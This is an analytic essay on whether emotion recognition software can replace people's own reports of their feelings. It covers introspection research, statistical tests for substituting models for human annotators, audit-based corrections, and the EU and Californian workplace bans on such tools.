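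Critics of self-reports often cite Nisbett and Wilson's paper, but its main argument is about whether people know the causes of their responses. Nisbett and Wilson accept that almost all psychologists and philosophers would say a person knows her own emotions better than an observer does. An accountant who blames a spreadsheet for her annoyance could be wrong about the cause, which was really a noisy fan, and still be right that she was annoyed.

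But some of their evidence does raise doubts about reports of feelings. In one experiment, people agreed to repeat a learning task with painful electric shocks. Those given a poor reason for repeating it learned faster and showed smaller skin responses than those given a good one, which suggested that the shocks bothered them less. But they did not report significantly less pain. Either the shocks really felt different and their reports didn't reflect it, or the skin responses reflected something other than pain.

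People can also be wrong about their bodies, including how fast their hearts are beating. In another experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe, people who feared snakes heard a recorded rhythm they believed was their heartbeat. The experimenters had made it speed up before electric shocks but stay steady during pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats.

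The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even people's descriptions of their current experience. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) gives an example in which his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He honestly considers whether he is, finds no anger and says so. But he thinks he is usually wrong in such situations, and writes, "My wife reads my face better than I introspect."

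Whether the example favours the face over the report depends on what anger is. If anger includes a tendency to slam plates and give short answers, Schwitzgebel's wife can observe it even when he misses it. If anger is only an experience, it is less clear how she could correct him. Schwitzgebel thinks he had the experience but failed to notice it. The example can't establish this, because his wife would have seen the same face whether or not he had the experience. She also knew about the dishes and had years of practice reading his moods, which most software lacks.

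Andreotta (2023) offers a compromise in *Partial First‑Person Authority*, arguing that people know their sensations and beliefs directly but have to interpret them to know their emotions. He borrows an example from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt her face flush and her stomach flutter on a date and concluded that she was attracted to the man. She then went home, threw up and spent a week in bed with flu. She had noticed the fluttering correctly but mistaken a symptom of flu for attraction.

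Andreotta also cites studies in which people from Europe and Taiwan coloured in where on the body they felt each emotion, and chose similar places. This shows that people associate emotions with sensations, but not that they always work out the emotion from the sensation. Still, his distinction helps to separate claims that "self-report" usually lumps together:

| Claim | Example | Speaker's authority | What could correct it |
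|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation | "My stomach is fluttering" | Strong | Signs that she is lying or has chosen the wrong word |
| Emotion | "I'm attracted to him" | Partial | Later events, her behaviour, people who know her |
| Cause | "It's because of the meeting" | Weak | Experiments or records in which the cause varies |
| Bodily state | "My heart is racing" | Very weak | A measurement |

### Four views of what counts as the truth

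Moulds and colleagues argue that a person's own report is the standard for felt emotion. In their view, the feeling defines an emotional episode, and nobody is better qualified than the person herself to correct her claim to be sad. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Knowledge* retells an old joke that makes a similar point about behaviourists, who held that psychology should study only observable behaviour: one greets another with "You feel fine! How do I feel?" A further argument is that nobody could have learned which faces go with sadness unless some people had said they were sad.

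A person's reports can contradict each other. Someone may write "fine" at noon and decide in the evening that she had been miserable all day. If every report were correct by definition, the evening report could not correct the earlier one. The view that self-reports are the ground truth is more plausible if the standard is what she would sincerely say after paying attention to how she feels. A diary entry could then be wrong, but the correction would still have to come from her.

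Kaur and colleagues treat the report as one fallible signal among several. They say that no objective ground truth for emotion exists, so researchers can only compare signals. This may seem to make it impossible to say which signal is better, but a third measure can help. Suppose a study has reports (R), a tool's scores (T) and a behavioural measure (B), such as how curtly someone writes to colleagues. If the three are related only through the feeling, and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the reports and the feeling is

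r(R, feeling) = √[r(R,T) × r(R,B) / r(T,B)]

For example, if reports correlate at 0.2 with the tool and at 0.4 with behaviour, and the tool correlates at 0.2 with behaviour, the result for reports is √0.4, or about 0.63. The same calculation for the tool gives √(0.2 × 0.2 / 0.4), or about 0.32. The reports are therefore the better measure, although nobody has observed the feeling directly.

The weakness of this method is its assumption that the measures' errors are unrelated. If difficult work makes people both scowl and write curtly, the tool and the behaviour will agree for a reason unrelated to anger, and the calculation will overrate the tool. The "feeling" in the formula is also only what the three measures share, which might be workload.

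A third view is that expressions or bodily signals reveal feelings that people hide or fail to notice. Kaur and colleagues attribute a moderate version to Paul Ekman and others, who hold that faces contain rich information about feelings even if expressions are not universal. The best argument for a stronger version is that a facial expression or skin response does not depend on the person noticing, remembering or admitting anything. If Schwitzgebel's wife is right about the dishes, she has detected something that his report missed.

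But someone still has to interpret a signal that bypasses the person's judgement. A larger skin response could come from fear, excitement or effort, as earlier experiments found. To show that a certain movement reveals hidden anger, researchers need cases where they know from other evidence that people were hiding anger. That evidence might be later confessions, which are also self-reports, or acts such as sabotage, which could have had other motives.

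Barrett denies that there is always a correct category to find. According to Andreotta, Barrett's 2017 book *How Emotions Are Made* argues that the brain constructs emotions by giving meaning to sensations, and that no emotion has its own distinctive pattern in the face, body or brain. Barrett concludes that the accuracy of an emotion label "has no scientific meaning". People can still ask whether two observers agree, or whether a label fits a social norm. On this view, if the accountant calls her state "focused" and her colleagues call it "annoyed", no further fact about her determines which label is correct.

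Andreotta objects that people sometimes discover emotions they already had. He imagines a worker who becomes rude to a colleague after the colleague's promotion, and realises he is jealous only when others point it out. If the worker had not constructed any jealousy, it is hard to say what the others noticed. A defender of Barrett could reply that they noticed his rudeness, and that he later agreed to call it jealousy. The two sides disagree about whether a lasting tendency to act in a certain way counts as an emotion, and camera data can't resolve that.

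Barrett's argument also gives no special authority to a tool. If no independent fact makes "anger" correct, then a tool's 90% agreement with annotators shows only that it usually picks the same labels they do. Moulds and colleagues use her theory to defend self-reports, since the person is the one having the experience. The argument is weaker for simpler questions, because even if there is no fact about whether someone was annoyed or frustrated, there may still be a fact about whether they were having a bad time.

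### Why a flawed report does not make the tool right

Suppose the question is only whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. If the report is right with probability r, the tool with probability t, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree,

odds that the report is right = r(1 − t) / [t(1 − r)]

If a person's own report is right 80% of the time and the emotion recognition tool 60%, only the report is right in 32% of cases and only the tool in 12%, so the report is right in 73% of the disagreements. The report is still the better choice, even though it is wrong one time in five. The tool is the better choice only in situations where it is more accurate than the report.

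A person's report and the tool's label can both be wrong when there are more than two possible answers. The accountant's diary entry is "focused" and the tool's label is "anger", but she may have been bored. Proof that she wasn't focused would then discredit her diary entry without supporting the tool's label.

A researcher can't tell from a mismatch alone how accurate the tool or the person's report is. To favour the tool, the researcher needs evidence about the same claim that is independent of both. The kind of evidence that could work depends on the case.

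### A worker who says "fine" to a manager

A worker who has a bad week about one time in five might tell her manager "I'm fine" in 95% of her good weeks and 90% of her bad ones. Hearing this should lower the manager's estimate of the chance that she is having a bad week only from 20% to about 19%. The manager learns almost nothing from her answer, but that doesn't mean she is unhappy.

An employee who hides her feelings from her manager may still know exactly what they are, so she can still be the authority on them. Anyone who takes self-reports as the standard should want a sincere one, perhaps from an anonymous survey, and can ignore what she told her manager.

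An employee who says she is "fine" to hide a bad week from her manager has the same reason to smile, so her face may not reveal what she hides. The errors in her report and in the tool's output are then not independent, and both may wrongly suggest that she is content. A manager who took their agreement as confirmation would be more confident without knowing any more about how she feels.

Anonymous reports could provide evidence for the tool. If its scores during meetings with managers predicted what workers later wrote anonymously better than the workers' statements to their managers did, the scores would reflect something the workers had left out. This would favour the tool over statements to a manager, but not over self-reports in general, since the scores and the statements would both be judged against the anonymous reports.

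### A concentrating worker labelled angry

The accountant has less reason to lie if nobody else reads her diary, and "focused" describes a state she can notice as it happens. If her sincere report is the standard, then it is correct. Even if it is only one fallible signal, it is stronger evidence than the tool's output, because people often lower their brows during difficult work and anger is comparatively rare. On Barrett's view, "anger" may be the label most onlookers would choose, but that only shows how they interpret her face.

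To check whether the tool interpreted the scowl correctly, the researcher needs evidence other than the scowl. Behaviour that anger makes more likely and concentration does not, such as snapping at a colleague who interrupts, could provide it. The researcher should compare tasks of similar difficulty, since people may also snap when they are busy. If high anger scores still predicted such behaviour after the researcher accounted for the diary entries, the scores would probably contain some information about irritation that the diary lacked.

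The accountant might also remember later that she had been annoyed. Her memory would be stronger evidence if she reported it before seeing the tool's output, because a chart labelled "anger" could lead her to reinterpret an ordinary half-hour.

### A driver unaware of fatigue

A driver who says "I'm not tired" may mean that he doesn't feel sleepy, or that he is fit to drive. He is a good judge of the first but a poor judge of the second. His report and a warning from a camera that detects slow blinking can both be correct, because a person can feel alert and still react slowly.

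This is the most favourable of the four cases for an instrument, because researchers can observe the outcome without having to define an emotion. They can record whether the car drifts out of its lane or how quickly the driver responds to brake lights. If the camera's warnings predict these lapses better than the driver's own ratings do, the warnings are the better guide to his fitness to drive.

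The lapses show that the driver was impaired, but they don't show that he secretly felt tired. A camera that predicted them might still be unable to detect anger or sadness, for which there is no outside check comparable to a lane marking.

### A patient who cannot speak

A patient who can't speak may still be able to report what she feels by nodding, blinking in answer to questions or pointing to a picture, and such an answer deserves much the same authority as a spoken one. But a patient who can't communicate at all can still be in pain, so pain can't depend on being reported. Anyone who treats reports as the standard therefore has to accept that feelings exist without reports, and that others must sometimes estimate those feelings from weaker evidence.

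When a patient cannot speak, an inaccurate tool may still be useful because no better signal is available. Its accuracy among people who can speak is relevant but not enough to show that it works for her, since her illness may have changed how her face moves.

Giving a painkiller provides an independent check on the tool. If its pain score rises before a dose and falls afterwards, and nurses who don't know when she received the dose also see her become more comfortable, the score probably reflects pain to some degree. A sedative would be a poor test because it could relax her face without relieving the pain. Patients who regain their speech can also describe what they remember feeling, although they may give too much weight to the worst and last moments.

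Some patients will never be able to confirm the tool's score. If a stroke has paralysed the facial muscles the tool relies on, a low score may mean only that the patient's face can't move.

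## When can a tool replace human labels, and when should it not?

Whether a tool can replace human labels depends on whose labels they are and how the results will be used. A research team labelling 400 hours of recorded meetings can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a decision to dismiss someone.

### A procedure for deciding

The team first has to decide whether the tool should measure facial movement, perceived emotion or felt emotion. "Detect anger" could mean detecting lowered brows, predicting which faces viewers would call angry, or predicting when people would report anger. Certified coders supply the standard for movement, a panel of observers for perceived emotion, and the people in the recordings for felt emotion.

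Before testing any tool, the team should measure how well people agree on that target. If trained observers rarely agree about contempt in these recordings, a tool has no stable judgement to reproduce, and clearer instructions or different categories would help more than better software. For felt emotion, the nearest equivalent is to have each person rate the same half-hour twice, ten minutes apart, and check whether the two ratings are similar.

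The test needs recordings made where the tool will run, with the same cameras and lighting, of people who were not in the training data. The stress model for remote workers, for example, failed on new people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) also warn in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a language model may have seen a popular public collection during training, so it may be recalling the labels.

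A good overall score can hide a failure in one group. Suppose a tool is right about 93% of 900 clips of people without glasses and 63% of 100 clips of people with glasses. Its overall accuracy is 90%. The team should set a minimum accuracy for each group in advance and collect enough clips to detect a failure. With only 20 clips of people with glasses, this tool would have about a 9% chance of scoring 80% or more.

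Then comes the cost of a wrong label. If acting on a false alarm costs a, failing to act on a true case costs b, and p is the probability that the label is right, acting is worthwhile when

p > a / (a + b)

In an earlier example, an office worker's scowl meant anger 16% of the time. If the tool only offers to add a note to her diary, a missed entry might be nine times as bad as a needless prompt. The threshold for acting is then a 10% chance of anger, so the prompt is worthwhile. If a manager would reprimand her, and a wrongful reprimand is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 95%, and a scowl is not enough evidence. These weights are judgements, but writing them down makes it harder to move a tool from one use to the other without anyone noticing.

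### Testing a tool against a panel of annotators

When the target is perceived emotion, the team can formally test whether the tool represents a panel of human annotators about as well as one more annotator would. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues does this, and it needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose annotators A, B and C and a tool have labelled the same 100 clips. To compare the tool with A, the researcher scores each of them on every clip by the share of B and C who chose the same label. Whichever scores higher gets a point, and both get a point for a tie. If the tool scores higher on 20 clips, A scores higher on 15, and they tie on 65, the tool has 85 points and A has 80. Dividing by the 100 clips gives their "advantage probabilities", ρ(tool) = 0.85 and ρ(A) = 0.80.

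The tool does not have to beat A outright. Because software is cheaper than people, the researcher chooses an allowance, ε, and tests whether

ρ(tool) > ρ(A) − ε

Calderon and colleagues used an allowance (ε) of 0.1 when the human annotators were crowd workers, 0.15 when they were skilled and 0.2 when they were experts. In the example, an allowance of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the tool wins against A. With no allowance, the p-value would be 0.20 and the tool would not win. The allowance can therefore change the result, so researchers should set it before they see the data.

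The researcher repeats the comparison with B and then C set aside, and corrects for having run three tests. The tool passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, here at least two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results could vary within a dataset. One dataset contained ratings, on ten aspects, of the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. Every model passed the test for sensitivity but failed it for four other aspects. The harder aspects often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A team should therefore test a tool on each emotion of interest, since one that passes the test for happiness may fail it for anger.

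The test requires the same people to label every item, which crowd workers seldom do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one of them with the model's, and compare the agreement among the labels before and after, using Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if agreement does not fall by more than 10% of the existing disagreement. In symbols, if R is the agreement among the people,

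largest acceptable fall = 0.1 × (1 − R)

About 100 items were often enough. FER+, one of the 20 collections, consists of face pictures with crowd-sourced emotion labels. Human agreement on it was 0.51, so a model could lower agreement by at most about 0.05, to 0.46, and still pass. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.54. The five models with downloadable weights lowered it to between 0.28 and 0.42, so they failed. Across all the collections, models passed in 71 of 201 model-collection pairs, or 95 when each model used its best prompt.

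Two limitations of this test matter for emotion research. First, the acceptable fall in agreement grows as people disagree more, so a model passes more easily when human agreement is low. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Second, a model can pass for the whole panel but fail for some groups within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in every group when they tested 13 demographic groups separately. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

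### Why a pass does not replace the person's own report

Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal tool under their test always gives the annotators' majority vote. If two of three annotators would call the accountant's face angry, the ideal tool labels it "anger", whatever she wrote in her diary. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators. For example, a tool could pass either test for arousal in the unscripted MuSE recordings and still miss what the speakers reported.

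The method also requires annotators to be interchangeable. A, B and C can stand in for one another because they all watch the same clip. Only the accountant knows first-hand how she felt during her half-hour, so the researcher has no panel of people in her position from which to set one aside.

A researcher could treat the person's own report as the standard and check whether the tool agrees with it more closely than an outside annotator does. Language models often would, as they did on the social media posts that Li and colleagues studied, though kappa with the post writers' own labels ranged only from 0 to 0.45 for both models and people. Closer agreement would justify replacing the outside annotator with the tool, but not replacing the person's own report, because that report is the standard for the comparison.

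### Correcting a tool's totals with an audit

A tool that is too inaccurate to replace reports can still reduce the number of reports a researcher needs, if the aim is a total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to do this. The researcher runs the tool on a large set of clips, collects reports for a small random sample as well, and uses the sample to measure how far the tool's total is off:

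corrected share = tool's share in the large set − (tool's share in the audit − reported share in the audit)

Suppose the tool marks 30% of 5,000 clips as negative. In a random sample of 200 other clips from the same source, it marks 29% as negative, while people report negative feelings in 19%. The tool's share is 10 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 5,000 clips is 30 − 10 = 20%.

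How precise this estimate is depends on how often the tool and the reports disagree about the same clip. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(V(tool − report) / n + V(tool) / N)

where n is the number of audited clips, N is the number in the large set, and V is the variance. Suppose the tool alone says "negative" in 15% of audited clips and the report alone does in 5%. The difference between them is then 1 in 15% of clips, −1 in 5% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19. The margin comes to about 6 points. The 200 reports by themselves would have given an estimate of 19% with a margin of about 5 points, so the 5,000 tool labels have added nothing.

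A better tool changes the picture:

| | Weaker tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's share of negative clips in the 5,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Tool's share in the 200 audited clips | 29% | 29% |
| Reported share in the audited clips | 19% | 27% |
| Only the tool says "negative" | 15% | 3% |
| Only the report says "negative" | 5% | 1% |
| Corrected estimate | 20% | 28% |
| Margin of the corrected estimate | 6.2 points | 3.0 points |
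| Margin from the 200 reports alone | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |

With the better tool, the margin is half as wide as with the reports alone. The researcher would need about 820 reports to reach the same precision without the tool.

Even the weaker tool can help somewhat if the researcher gives its labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every tool label by a number, λ. A suitable λ guarantees that the estimate's variance is no higher than it would be with human labels alone. With the weaker tool, the best λ is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 19.4% with a margin of 4.8 points. Roughly 256 reports alone would have given the same margin, so the gain is small for the work of filming 5,000 clips.

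The correction works only if the audited clips resemble the rest of the data. If workers skip the audit when they are miserable, it will include too few negative clips, and the correction will move the total in the wrong direction. A new camera or a software upgrade can make last year's audit useless; in the Chinese office, an upgrade shifted recorded valence. The formula also treats clips as independent, so a team with many clips from each person should compute the margin from differences between people. An audit of the whole office can correct the total for one department, or for people with glasses, only if it includes enough clips from that group.

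This kind of audit does not correct individual labels. The weaker tool's total may now be right to within 6 points, but people reported negative feelings for only 14 of every 29 clips it marks as negative (48%). For the better tool, the figure is 26 of 29 (90%), which is still below the 95% threshold for a reprimand.

### Five uses compared

| Use | Standard to test against | Cost of a wrong label | What the tool can do |
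|---|---|---|---|
| Coding facial movements | Certified human coders | Noise in a study | Replace coders for the movements it detects well |
| Prompting someone's memory | The person's answer | A needless question | Choose when to ask; the person supplies the label |
| Following a group's mood | Reports from a random sample | A misguided policy | Reduce the number of reports, with regular audits |
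| Safety alerts | Lapses and accidents | A false alarm or a missed danger | Warn of impairment, even against the person's own view |
| Judging one employee | The employee's sincere reports | Pay, promotion or a job | Nothing that the evidence supports |

Coding facial movements is the easiest case because a person can check the tool's labels against the video. A team would still need to decide for each action unit whether to use the tool. FaceReader 7 detected lowered brows well but tightened lips poorly, so a team could use it for brows and keep human coders for lips.

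A tool can be far less accurate if it only prompts people to report what happened, because their answers correct its mistakes. When office workers saw spikes in their own charts, a few remembered events that they had left out of their diaries. A prompt such as "Did anything happen around 11:20?" can leave out the tool's guess about the emotion, since seeing the word "anger" could influence the person's answer.

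Group trends are suited to audits, but an employer can measure a group's mood more cheaply and directly with an anonymous survey of 200 people, which needs no cameras. Software is worth using only if the extra precision justifies the cost and the intrusion, and the example above shows that a mediocre tool may add no precision.

A high rate of false alarms can be acceptable for safety alerts. Suppose a driver is dangerously tired in 10 of every 1,000 minutes, and a camera sounds a buzzer in 9 of those minutes and in 20 of the other 990. About two-thirds of the alarms are false, but a needless buzz does little harm compared with a crash. If the company copies the same alarms into the driver's personnel file, most of the entries will be wrong, and the harm will fall on the driver. The calculation also covers only drowsiness, and the automated-driving study gives no reason to trust a camera that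 warns of fear.

Tools have the weakest evidence behind them, and their errors do the most harm, when they are used to judge one employee. In the Japanese study, facial happiness and reported burnout had a correlation of −0.30. If both measures follow a normal distribution and a company picks out the 10% of staff with the least happy faces, about 22% of them will be among the 10% with the most burnout, compared with 10% if staff were picked at random. The tool therefore does better than chance, but nearly four in five of the people it picked out would be wrongly flagged.

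### Letting people correct their labels

A person who can see and change the tool's output can correct some mistakes that no general model would catch, such as when the tool in the office study labeled yawns as surprise. These corrections are more useful if the display describes the movement ("brow lowered, 9:10 to 9:20") and leaves the emotion blank, because people can agree that the brow was lowered without accepting the label "anger".

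An uncorrected label is weak evidence that the tool was right. If 30 of 100 labels are wrong and a busy worker corrects ten of them, 20 of the 90 she left alone are still wrong. A developer who treated all 90 as confirmed and trained on them would teach the model its own errors. People may also accept a label because it sounds plausible. To measure accuracy, the developer should collect people's own reports of their feelings for a random sample of moments before showing them any output, and keep these reports separate from the corrections.

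Who can see the record matters as much as the tools for editing it. If a manager can read both the original label and the correction, a worker has reason to change "sad" to "content" whether or not she feels content, and an unusually high number of corrections may look suspicious. Storing the record on the worker's device and letting her delete it would remove that pressure, provided her employer can't demand a copy.

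### The European ban

In the European Union, most employers cannot use such tools on their staff. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, including faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not software that judges the tone of a written article. It is less clear whether the ban covers inferences from a transcript of recorded speech.

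The guidelines distinguish movement from emotion much as researchers do. They treat software as recognising emotion if it infers from a newsreader's smiles that she is happy, but not if it only counts the smiles. They classify pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so a camera that warns a tired pilot needs no exception.

"Workplace" is a broad term that includes shops, cars, temporary sites and virtual spaces, and covers trainees, volunteers, contractors and job applicants. A call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger, for example to help staff cope with angry callers, but it may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger. The European Commission would also allow a tool for an employee's own training if the results are not shared with those responsible for personnel decisions and do not affect the working relationship. A private diary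 prompt might be defensible on similar grounds, but the guidelines' example concerns only training.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The European Commission thinks it does, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that neither the ban nor its recital mentions intentions, and considers the ban narrower than the definition. A tool that predicts from a worker's voice that she means to resign may or may not be banned.

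Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban. The first is scientific. The recital cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These are three of the four criteria in Barrett and colleagues' review, which a footnote in the guidelines leads to. The second reason is the imbalance of power at work and in education, combined with the intrusiveness of the systems. This could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups, according to the recital's text as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.

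The recital limits the exceptions to systems on the market "strictly for medical or safety reasons" and gives therapeutic use as an example. A general mood dashboard that an employer called a health measure would have difficulty meeting that description.

Emotion recognition remains legal elsewhere, such as in shops, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Developers and users will have to manage risks, check their data and provide human oversight. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

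### California's AB 1883

California's governor signed a similar ban on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), adds sections 1580 to 1583 to the state's Labor Code. These sections bar employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data (measurements of nervous system activity).

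The law is broader than the European ban because it covers tools that collect employees' communications and activities as well as their biometrics. It therefore appears to cover software that scans work emails for signs of unhappiness. It is also narrower, because it protects current employees and its definitions do not mention applicants. Public employers, including the University of California, must comply too.

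The ban has no medical exception. Its clause on safety allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Read literally, this makes safety a separate exception, so an employer could infer a crane operator's panic to prevent an accident. Barnes & Thornburg summarise the clause as allowing safety tools only if they do not perform the prohibited functions. A court may have to decide between these readings.

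Another exemption covers aircraft development and work on national security, military, space or defence products. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Earlier drafts, shown in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would also have let employees sue. They would have restricted inferences from the way people walk, facial recognition in disciplinary decisions, and inferences about religion or disability, but legislators removed all these provisions, including the right to sue.

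The California Farm Bureau objected in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill severely restrained safety and management tools such as productivity monitoring. That criticism fits the early drafts better than the final text, which restricts productivity monitoring only if the software infers emotion or collects neural data.

Unlike the European recital, the Californian text gives no scientific reason for the ban. Its only formal finding is that the subject concerns the whole state. HRKatha, a human-resources news site, reports that the debate centred on banning unreliable emotion detection while still allowing other surveillance for safety.

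### What better accuracy would change

Some objections to these tools would no longer apply if the tools were accurate. A worker who looks angry while concentrating would not have to explain her expression, and a group would not get worse scores because the software misread their resting expressions. Employers would not waste money on problems that did not exist. Anyone who opposes emotion recognition only for these reasons should be willing to reconsider when a tool passes good tests on the people it would assess.

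Other objections would remain or grow stronger if the tool were perfectly accurate. A manager could use it to learn which employees were afraid of losing their jobs, and so were unlikely to ask for a raise, or to identify an employee who was becoming depressed before she had decided whether to tell anyone. If the tool were inaccurate, she could at least say it was wrong. Many workers could not safely refuse the camera, and those who knew it was running would have to manage their expressions all day, which would add emotional labour to jobs that had not required it.

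The scope of the European ban suggests that accuracy was not the only concern. The same voice software may be legal when a call centre uses it on customers and illegal when it uses it on employees, even if the software makes the same errors with both. Customers can hang up, whereas employees depend on the company for their income.

Employers and developers have a serious case for using emotion recognition at work. Surveys are infrequent, people tire of them, and a worker may tell her manager that she is fine when she is close to burning out. Software could show that a team's mood had fallen after a schedule change, in time to reverse the change. The European Commission acknowledges benefits in safety and medical care, and mentions wellbeing applications among the existing uses. Developers can add that managers already judge people's moods by eye, with prejudices that nobody measures, whereas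 a company could at least audit software for bias. Neither law restricts these judgments by managers.

The argument about managers shows that human judgement also needs scrutiny, but not that software would replace it. A manager with a dashboard still has her own impressions, along with a chart that seems to confirm them. A camera can also store thousands of readings a day for uses nobody has yet proposed, whereas a manager's glance leaves no record.

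The argument about early warning is better, but it supports a limited design. To know that the software works, the company must collect honest reports from a sample of staff, who will give them only if they trust that their answers can't harm them. If they do, the company can learn much from the reports alone. An audit based on reports from staff who lack that trust will be unreliable, and so will any total the company corrects with it.
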